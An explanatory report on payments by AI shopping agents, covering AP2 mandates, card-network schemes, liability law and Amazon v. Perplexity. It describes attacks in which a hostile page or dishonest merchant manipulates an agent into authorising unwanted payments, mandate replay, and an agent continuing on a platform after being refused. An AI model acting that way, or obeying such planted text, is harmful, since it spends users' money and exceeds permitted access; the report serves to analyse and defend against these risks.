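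The payments industry is replacing the click a user makes to approve a payment with mandates and card tokens. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. A card token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions, such as use by one agent or for one purchase.

### The parts of an AP2 purchase

Google published AP2 in September 2025. The first version mainly covered purchases that the user approves at checkout. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*). Google has since handed the specification to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys.

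AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. For Maya's flight, they would be:

- the shopping agent, which is her travel agent;
- the merchant, which is the airline;
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds her card details and releases a payment token;
- the merchant payment processor, which collects the money for the airline;
- the trusted surface, a screen on which Maya approves the purchase.

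The trusted surface must run on conventional software, with no AI model involved, because the model could misdescribe what Maya is approving.

AP2 has two types of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the airline. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the wallet, the payment processor and, where necessary, the card network. This split lets each company see only what it needs. Either mandate can be closed, authorising one finished order, or open, setting limits for an order not yet created.

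### Buying with the user present

If Maya is available at checkout, the purchase follows these steps, condensed from AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart. The airline signs the finished checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent chooses a card from the wallet and drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
3. The trusted surface shows Maya the contents. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the signed mandates.
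4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with the current order and asks its processor to collect the money.
6. The processor checks that the payment mandate matches this checkout. It then issues a signed payment receipt, and the airline issues a signed checkout receipt.

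Both closed mandates contain the same hash:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(C)

Here C is the checkout that the airline signed. If a thief attached Maya's payment mandate to a different order, the two would not match and the payment would fail.

### Buying with the user absent

Maya might instead want the agent to keep looking overnight. Before she leaves, she approves an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate on the trusted surface. When the agent finds a flight, it drafts the closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and presents them together with the open ones.

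In AP2, each open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so another agent that steals the mandate cannot use it. The open payment mandate contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, which ties Maya's spending limit to her shopping instructions. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, which links the two.

| | Maya present | Maya absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | The finished order | Limits on a future order |
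| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, after she approves | The agent, with its own key |
| What the other companies check | The order is the one she approved | The order falls within her limits |

The signature representing Maya's approval may not come from her own key. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer, such as her bank, gives her a digital credential for signing the mandates. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the mandate on its own trusted surface and signs with the provider's key. The airline then relies on the provider's statement that Maya approved. That may be enough to complete a sale, but it is weaker evidence if Maya later accuses the provider of misrepresenting what she wanted.

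### Maya's mandate and Failures A and B

Suppose the agent has searched for flights and Maya wants it to book the best available option overnight. In plain language, her two open mandates could contain these fields:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
  Allowed merchants   Airline X, Airline Y
  Acceptable items    X 210, arriving 12 January, refundable fare
                      Y 85, arriving 12 January, refundable fare
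  Quantity            1
  Agent's key         Maya's travel agent
  Expires             8:00 tomorrow

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
  Maximum amount      $600
  Allowed payees      Airline X, Airline Y
  Allowed card        Maya's card ending 7731
  Linked to           hash of the checkout mandate above
  Agent's key         Maya's travel agent
  Expires             8:00 tomorrow
```

AP2 has no ready-made limit for a travel date or a refund. Its "execution date" controls only when the payment happens. The example works around the missing limits by listing particular fares as acceptable items, so the agent must find them before Maya signs. If both fares sell out, the agent has to come back to her.

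Developers can define new limits, such as "refundable only". A company that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and can ask Maya for direct approval instead. This default is safe, but it would interrupt her more often until airlines and wallets support the new limit. Existing fields can also be ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example in its documentation gives 100.50, so two companies could read Maya's limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

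Under these mandates, the wallet refuses the payment in Failure A because the seller is not an allowed payee. This works only if the payee list is in the payment mandate, because the merchant checks the checkout mandate, and in Failure A the merchant is the criminal.

In Failure B, the airline must refuse the order because the non-refundable ticket for 19 January is not among the acceptable items. The wallet would have accepted the order, since the price, payee and card all satisfy the payment mandate.

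Both results change if the agent went wrong before it drafted the mandates:

| | Mandates list the right sellers and fares | Agent went wrong before drafting them |
|---|---|---|
| Failure A | The wallet refuses the payment | The payment goes through if the hostile page got the seller onto the list |
| Failure B | The airline refuses the order | The order goes through because the list contains the 19 January ticket |

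If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, AP2 requires the agent to first repeat back what it expects to buy. Maya could therefore catch either mistake on the trusted surface, though user approval has limits. If she signs anyway, every later check compares the purchase with the wrong list.

### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects a chatbot to a shop's own checkout, in September 2025. *Why payments are building agent standing first*, a post by the web-agent company TinyFish, describes the protocol's allowance fields, which limit what a payment can cover, and its risk signals, which help the companies involved judge whether a payment is fraudulent. The protocol powered ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*.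 OpenAI retired that feature in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that few people had used it and that retailers had balked at a 4% fee.

Visa has one system for agent payments and another for identifying agents. Visa Intelligent Commerce gives an agent a card token that only that agent can use, within limits the cardholder sets. The Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise the agent through signed web requests, which use the same technique as Web Bot Auth.

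Mastercard Agent Pay also combines registered agents with card tokens. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*, Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the user's authorisation, and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2.

| Scheme | What it authenticates | What it limits | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant's checkout and the approval behind it | Merchant, items, amount, card, repeat payments | Signed mandates and receipts |
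| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment credential for a shop's checkout | What the payment can cover | The allowance and risk signals |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The cardholder and the agent using the token | Amount, merchant, when to ask | The instruction linked to the payment |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent contacting the shop | No spending limit of its own | A signature that the shop can log |
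| Mastercard Agent Pay | The registered agent | Which agent can use the token | With Verifiable Intent, what the user authorised |

These schemes can work together. A shop could recognise an agent through Visa's protocol, check an AP2 mandate, and take payment with a card token.

Companies have announced more than they have put into general use. AP2 is an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for shopping through agents, and is active only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of AP2 to test.

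The card networks are further along. In Visa's Agentic Ready programme, banks test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants. According to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated banking framework in March, and Visa expanded its programme globally in April. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's agents would be able to pay wherever merchants accept Visa, but gave no launch date. ChatGPT Wallet began a limited rollout in November. The tests and announcements don't show how many ordinary purchases agents now make.

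### Using a valid mandate twice or in the wrong place

A genuine mandate can still authorise a payment that it shouldn't. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, using the first version of AP2. They focused on what happens when many agents retry failed requests, run tasks in parallel and pass work to each other.

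In a replay, someone presents the same mandate more than once. An agent can do this by accident when it retries after a timeout, and an attacker could do so with a mandate copied from debugging logs.

In a context-binding failure, a mandate meant for one task or merchant authorises a payment for another. The signature is still valid because nobody has changed the mandate, but the payment system has not checked that the mandate belongs to the transaction. AP2's first version mentioned the risk of a mismatch between mandate and merchant, but left companies to decide how to prevent it.

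Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that every request must pass through before it reaches the merchant or payment processor. It applies two checks in addition to the signature and expiry time:

- **Context.** The signed mandate includes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action. The verifier calculates the same hash from the incoming request and rejects the request if the two differ:

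  H_ctx = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

- **Single use.** Each mandate contains a nonce, a number that works only once. The verifier looks for the nonce in a register and adds it in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

The researchers simulated three types of attack against four versions of the verifier:

| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same mandate used twice | Mandate moved to another task | Payment redirected |
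|---|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Single use only | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Context only | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The full verifier stopped every attack without rejecting any legitimate request. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second, and the register used at most about 12 megabytes. The researchers designed each check to block the attacks it faced, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The more useful finding is that a system needs both checks.

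The results come from a simulation with a mock merchant, and a real deployment would be harder. All the verifiers that might receive a mandate would have to share one reliable register. Otherwise, two of them could each accept the same mandate. The suggested 60-second time limit suits a closed mandate signed at checkout, but it is too short for an open mandate that must stay valid overnight while the agent waits for a cheaper flight.

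Version 0.2 of AP2 adds defences against replay. Its closed payment mandate identifies the payee and the exact checkout, and the agent must not sign another mandate for the same task until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. Conventional software has to enforce this rule, because a hijacked model might ignore it, but wallets and payment processors can decide whether to reject overlapping mandates. Aviv and colleagues still rate replay as a medium risk in version 0.2, and a somewhat higher one when several agents can use the same authorisation at once.

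### A valid signature on a bad purchase

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop an attacker who manipulates a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. Aviv and colleagues examined this problem in version 0.2. They identified 48 threats, rated eight as high risk, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built.

One attack starts with a user who wants a camera for at most $50:

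1. The agent's provider has changed the instructions of a subordinate agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request. It now accepts differences that the circumstances seem to justify.
2. A dishonest merchant writes in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and does not name a payee.
3. The shopping agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
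4. The trusted surface shows the terms to the user, with the extra $30 described as room for checkout costs. The user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and every signature and limit passes.

The attack works only if an internal check is weakened and the user accepts the explanation, so the demonstration shows that it is possible, not that it is common. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and state plainly when any seller could receive the money. It should also reject a maximum above the user's original limit. To check this, conventional software needs a reliable record of the original $50 limit, separate from the agent's draft.

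A mandate can enforce only the conditions that somebody wrote down, so an agent can make a bad purchase even when no attacker is involved. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law-firm briefing, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching all the user's specifications but leaving only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger would probably say that the need for a usable itinerary was too obvious to mention.

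Critics argue that a signature proves permission but not good judgement. It may not even prove that the agent did what the user permitted. Blackburn and colleagues, whose company sells a competing form of authorisation, point out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose. In AP2, the agent's signature shows only that someone used the agent's key. The signed limits show what the user approved, but the agent drafted them and may have left out something the user wanted.

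AP2's documentation partly accepts this criticism. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage from a bad choice. That is a realistic goal, and Maya would much rather risk $600 than everything her card allows. But the documentation also presents the signed mandate as what prevents an agent from "hallucinating" and making an incorrect purchase. A mandate can prevent an incorrect purchase only if the purchase breaks a stated limit.

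Signatures do help with other disputes. If the airline raises the price after Maya approves it, or someone uses her mandate for another order, the signed documents can show the discrepancy. They can also protect an airline from a customer who approved a purchase and later denies it. AP2 sets rules for checking the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but not for how long companies must keep them or how others can obtain them. As Luitel notes, it also does not specify who bears the loss.

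### What the networks require of agent providers

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. A provider must register with the network. Goodwin summarises its other duties as follows:

- verify the user's instruction and authenticate it;
- apply transaction controls that reflect the limits the user set;
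- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance on agent payments. Goodwin points out that following the network rules will probably protect a provider from network fines, but users can still claim that the provider broke their contract or exceeded the authority they gave it.

Visa's public rulebook also holds consumers responsible for an agent's actions "as if" they had started the transaction themselves, according to TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase*. The provider supplies the card token and information about the instruction, but has no role in authorising or settling the payment. It therefore has no formal place in resolving card disputes, even though it knows most about why Maya's agent chose 19 January. Network rules do not replace the statutory loss rules.

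The required records may not explain the mistake either. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that Visa requires payment instructions to be defined by the cardholder and order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. A confirmation can show which ticket the agent bought, but not how the agent interpreted Maya's request. If she booked a flight six months ahead, a company that kept the confirmation for only 120 days could also delete it before she travelled.

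Visa has described a new kind of dispute, in which the customer's intention and the merchant's processing both look valid but something goes wrong in the agent's work between them, according to an Associated Press report cited in TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec*. Failure B fits this description because Maya wanted a flight to Lisbon and the airline correctly sold the ticket the agent ordered. Existing card disputes usually concern whether the cardholder authorised the payment or whether the merchant delivered what it promised, and answering either question would not identify an agent's misreading as the cause.

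Even with agent-payment frameworks in place at Visa, Mastercard and American Express, it is still mostly unsettled who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong, according to Suresh in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article from the payment processor Worldpay.

### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

American Express made the clearest commitment when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026. The company said that "in the future" it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the industry faces a situation "that has not been figured out" when the agent has made an error but neither the merchant nor the cardholder has.

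American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard could. It issues cards, runs the network and deals with merchants itself, so it can see both sides of a transaction. On the other networks, separate banks usually serve the cardholder and the merchant, and they would have to agree on how to share the cost.

The terms published in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* contain several conditions:

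- The protection applies to US credit cards that American Express issues.
- The agent must be registered and use the company's developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The cardholder must first try to return the purchase, where possible.

An eligible claim can cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express may refuse a claim if the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time. When it published the terms, it was still developing the registration service that the protection depends on.

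Suppose Maya used an eligible card and a registered agent in Failure B. If the authenticated intent specified a refundable flight arriving on 12 January, the $540 ticket would deviate from it. The non-refundable fare should not block her claim, because the terms require a return only where possible. But if the agent had written "arriving 19 January, non-refundable" into the intent and Maya had approved it without noticing, the purchase would match the intent and the protection would not cover her loss, even though it began with the agent's misreading.

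## When the law treats the agent's act as the user's

If no promise like American Express's covers Failure B, Maya has to argue with the airline, which sold a non-refundable ticket for 19 January to someone using her account and card. She will say she never agreed to buy it. US law offers two ways to analyse her claim. One compares the software to a human agent, so the question is what authority Maya gave it. The other treats the software as a tool, so its orders count as hers.

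### How a human agent binds a principal

The standard summary of US agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement's account of agency, in which the principal, here Maya, agrees to give the agent power to affect her legal relations and she keeps a right to control the agent. If a human assistant had booked Maya's flight, the airline could hold her to the purchase on any of three grounds.

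Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent or led the agent to believe. An agent has it if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to do so, even if that belief is mistaken. If Maya said "Tuesday" and either of two Tuesdays would have made sense, an assistant who reasonably chose the wrong one had actual authority, and Maya must pay. As Cheong and colleagues explain, a principal bears the cost of mistakes, and of judgement calls she would not have made, as long as the agent stays within the authority given. Maya's request for a refundable flight was clearer, so an assistant who knowingly bought a non-refundable one had no actual authority.

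An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. An agent can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have permission. If Maya had told the airline that her assistant books her travel, the airline could rely on that despite her private instruction about refunds, which it never heard.

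Ratification is approval after the event. Maya ratifies the purchase if she learns the important facts and then accepts it, for example by taking the flight. She must accept or reject the whole transaction, so she can't keep the seat and refuse the fare conditions. Silence can also count as ratification if a reasonable person would have objected, so Maya has good reason to complain promptly.

When an assistant exceeds their authority, the law usually gives somebody a claim against them. If Maya isn't bound by the contract, the airline can sue the assistant, because a person who makes a contract for someone else implicitly guarantees that they have the authority to do so. If apparent authority binds her, she has to pay the airline but can claim the loss from the assistant for disobeying her. An assistant with no money can still be sued, though the claim is worth little.

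### Software as a tool

None of this applies directly to Maya's software. Under the *Restatement*, a principal or an agent must be a person, which means a human being, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. According to its official commentary, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way its user didn't foresee, the consequences are the same as for any other faulty instrument.

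On this view, a court asks whether the airline could reasonably treat the order as Maya's, and it doesn't need to ask what authority the program had. Contract law generally judges agreement by outward conduct, so if Maya signs a form without reading it, an unspoken objection to one of its terms doesn't release her. The airline likewise can't see the instructions she gave her software. She chose the software, connected her card and set it to work, and the airline received an ordinary order.

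The two approaches often lead to the same result in Failure B, but they can differ:

| Circumstances of the purchase | Rules for a human agent | Software as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has told the airline that the agent buys for her | Apparent authority binds her | The order binds her |
| The agent uses her logged-in browser and the airline thinks she is there | Uncertain | The order binds her |
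| The airline has received her signed condition that the fare be refundable | The order doesn't bind her, because the airline can't reasonably believe that the agent had authority | She can probably cancel, because the airline had reason to know of the mistake |
| Maya discovers the error and takes the flight anyway | Ratification binds her | The order already bound her |

The gap is biggest when the agent uses a logged-in browser. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider believed about the agent's authority, and this airline didn't know there was an agent. It could rely instead on estoppel, a rule that stops a person from disowning a transaction if they carelessly led someone else to believe in it and that other person lost something by acting on the belief. But the airline might lose little if Maya reports the mistake within the hour, because it can put the seat back on sale, which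 it probably can't do if she reports it on the day of departure. Under agency law, whether she owes the $540 could therefore depend on how quickly she noticed the mistake, whereas under the tool view she would owe it either way.

The two approaches lead to more similar results in Failure A. A fraudulent seller who planted the text knows that Maya didn't want the purchase, and contract law doesn't let a party enforce a contract it obtained by fraud. Maya's difficulty is recovering the money, which depends mainly on the payment statutes.

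### US statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that is law in every US state except New York, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without an individual's review. Despite the name, the official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters assumed that the software would follow preset instructions, but they recognized that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act autonomously, and expected that courts could then adapt the definition.

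Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. If Maya's agent buys from the airline's website, she can't escape the purchase just by showing that no human on either side looked at it. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties reached an agreement and on what terms.

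The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a matching rule. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no test for when an agent's action counts as Maya's, so a court has to find one in state law.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may prove in any manner. One example in the commentary is a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock runs low. This example supports attributing the flight booking to Maya, but it doesn't quite match her case, because the computer's owner chose the rule that triggers the order, while Maya chose a goal and the model chose the flight.

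Section 10 deals with errors, and looks at first like Maya's best defence. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- the other party's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
- on learning of the error, the individual promptly reports it and says that they did not intend to be bound;
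- the individual takes reasonable steps to return whatever they received;
- the individual has not used it or gained any benefit from it.

Maya could satisfy the last three by writing to the airline at once and not flying. The first is a serious obstacle, because airline websites normally show the dates and fare before payment. Her agent had the chance to correct the order even though she never saw the page.

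The rule may not apply at all, because it covers an error "made by the individual", and Maya typed nothing into the airline's site. She could argue that if the software is only her tool, its error is hers, just as a mistyped number would be. The airline could reply that two programs dealt with each other and that the legislature wrote the rule for human errors. The official commentary gives the airline some support. It treats typing 1,000 instead of 100 as an error by the buyer. If the buyer's own computer system changes 100 to 1,000, however, the commentary calls that a "change", which the individual's special right does not cover.

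A different part of section 10 could help Maya more. If two parties have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors, and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an erroneous record that the other would have caught by following it too. If Maya and the airline had agreed to use payment mandates, hers required a refundable fare, and the airline didn't check it, she would have a strong argument for cancelling. The rule wouldn't help her with the date if the mandate contained the wrong week.

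Outside these cases, section 10 leaves the matter to the general law of mistake. A US court may cancel a contract for one party's mistake if the mistake was serious, that party did not bear the risk of it, and either the other party had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. An airline that sells a normal seat at a normal price has no reason to suspect a mistake, and a $540 loss is unlikely to make enforcement unconscionable. The statutes therefore lead to the same result for Maya in Failure B as the tool view.

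### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It has legal force only in countries whose legislatures enact it, in whole or in part. It comes closer than UETA to a direct rule on Maya's problem.

Its attribution rule first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing an automated system's actions. If there is none, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to make or perform the contract. Maya used her agent to buy a flight, so the order is hers. Since the test is use, she can't shift the purchase to the provider on the ground that it trained or hosts the model. Attribution is less clear when an agent is hijacked, because the attacker was arguably using it too.

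A separate provision on unexpected actions softens the result. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an automated system's action if, considering all the circumstances:

1. the person to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it; and
2. the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

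On the first condition, Maya would argue that she could hardly have expected a non-refundable ticket after asking for a refundable one. The airline would answer that agents are known to make mistakes and that she took the risk. She fails the second condition in any case, because thousands of people buy non-refundable tickets for 19 January on purpose and nothing in this order looked strange. If the agent had ordered forty seats in one passenger's name, the airline would have had good reason to suspect a mistake.

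The provision therefore gives users a reason to send their limits to the seller. The airline does not learn of a refund condition that Maya states only in her chat with her provider, but a signed mandate containing that condition would give the airline notice that she did not expect a non-refundable fare.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knows when its software makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded through a program that set its own prices. After Quoine changed some passwords, an oversight cut off Quoine's pricing software from outside market data on 19 April 2017, and most offers disappeared from the exchange.

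If the market had too few offers, B2C2's program would fall back to selling the currency ether at 10 bitcoin each. Quoine's system then calculated that two other customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price was B2C2's, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

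Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. No person at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer who had written the fallback. It asked whether, up to the time of the trades, he knew or should have known that nobody would accept such a price except by mistake, and whether he meant to profit from that. The majority found that he had set the price to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and Quoine lost on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances, and he thought such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

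The majority's method depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A programmer who writes "sell at 10" has decided in advance what the program will do. The method is much harder to apply to Maya's agent, because no engineer at the provider decided that it should buy a ticket for 19 January, and none of Maya's instructions led inevitably to that date.

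Even so, *Quoine* gives Maya little help with Failure B. When one party makes a mistake, a court looks at what the other party knew. The airline's booking system is probably deterministic, and its programmers had no reason to think that only a mistaken customer would buy a non-refundable ticket. The open question about a language model's knowledge would matter more if the airline's agent had recorded during the conversation that Maya's agent had the wrong week, and sold the ticket anyway. A court would then have to decide whether the airline knew what its software had written.

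### Amazon v. Perplexity: the March injunction

The leading US case on AI shopping agents concerns a different legal question, who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon in the user's account.

In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had earlier bought goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which risked making returns difficult for customers. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the two companies reached terms, then changed course. Comet also didn't label its web requests to show Amazon when the Assistant was active. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), this omission was central to the dispute because a label would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

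Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that weakened Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access those systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the judge's view, Amazon had not authorised the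 access, whether or not its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts. Facebook users had given it permission to use their accounts, but it continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. Perplexity's case looked very similar, because it too had continued with a user's permission after the platform refused.

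The injunction never took practical effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold until the appeal is decided.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

A three-judge panel lifted the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. To win under the part of the CFAA that it invoked, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel held that Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" a computer.

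Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the sequence that the court described:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
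4. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore had no direct contact with Amazon's. The digital-rights group EFF made this point in a brief that the court said gave the clearest description of the system.

The panel then considered who had accessed Amazon's system. The CFAA uses "whoever", a word that refers to a person, for those it punishes for accessing a computer, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). To decide between the user and Perplexity, the panel used *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court read "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel reasoned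 that these acts did not by themselves amount to entry, and that the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second step, which is open to argument. Perplexity's servers controlled where the Assistant went on the site, which is more than the maker of an ordinary browser does. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant did more than passively collect data, and that no earlier case was a close match. *Power Ventures* dealt mainly with authorisation and only briefly with what access meant.

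The rule of lenity also supported the panel's reading. Under that rule, courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes against liability, and the CFAA is also a criminal statute. If Perplexity's access were illegal, customers who sent the Assistant to Amazon might be guilty of helping Perplexity break the law. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose those customers to prosecution.

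The Californian claim failed too. The state law defines access more broadly than the federal law, to include causing input to a computer, but the claim still depends on which person accessed the system or caused the access. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. It called the alleged damage to the shopping experience abstract, since shoppers who chose to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant, and it found the evidence of a security risk limited. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

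### Amazon's next steps

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel decided the appeal on the record before it. If the district court finds that the software works differently, it may reach a different answer on access. Perplexity is free of the injunction for now, and no court has finally decided whether it broke the law.

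Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract terms, both in its new complaint and in its block on Meta's agent, Muse, which began on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's access violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that these go into secure storage.

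### What the ruling leaves open

The panel limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). The panel interpreted only one meaning of a single word in computer-access law, as applied to one product, and it was judging who would probably win.

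The product's design may further limit how far the August opinion applies. Comet's browser runs on the user's computer, but an OpenAI dot runs on a cloud computer, so the machine that contacts the shop doesn't belong to the user. A court could still decide that the user enters the site, because the dot follows her request, or it could decide that the company operating the cloud computer does. The opinion doesn't settle this, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

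Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what each provider does to help its users. At some point the provider becomes the one who acts, but nobody yet knows where that line is. He compares the case with *Cablevision*, in which the court held that customers who pressed "record" on a company's remote video recorders made the copies, not the company. He fears that drawing the line case by case will lead to inconsistent results and expensive litigation.

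The ruling also creates a problem for users, because if Maya is the one accessing the shop, she is also the one breaking its rules when it bans agents. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman sees a risk that if websites add more contractual restrictions, ordinary browsing would become legally risky for people who don't read them. But Amazon stated plainly that it didn't want these agents, and he can see why a company might expect the law to respect that.

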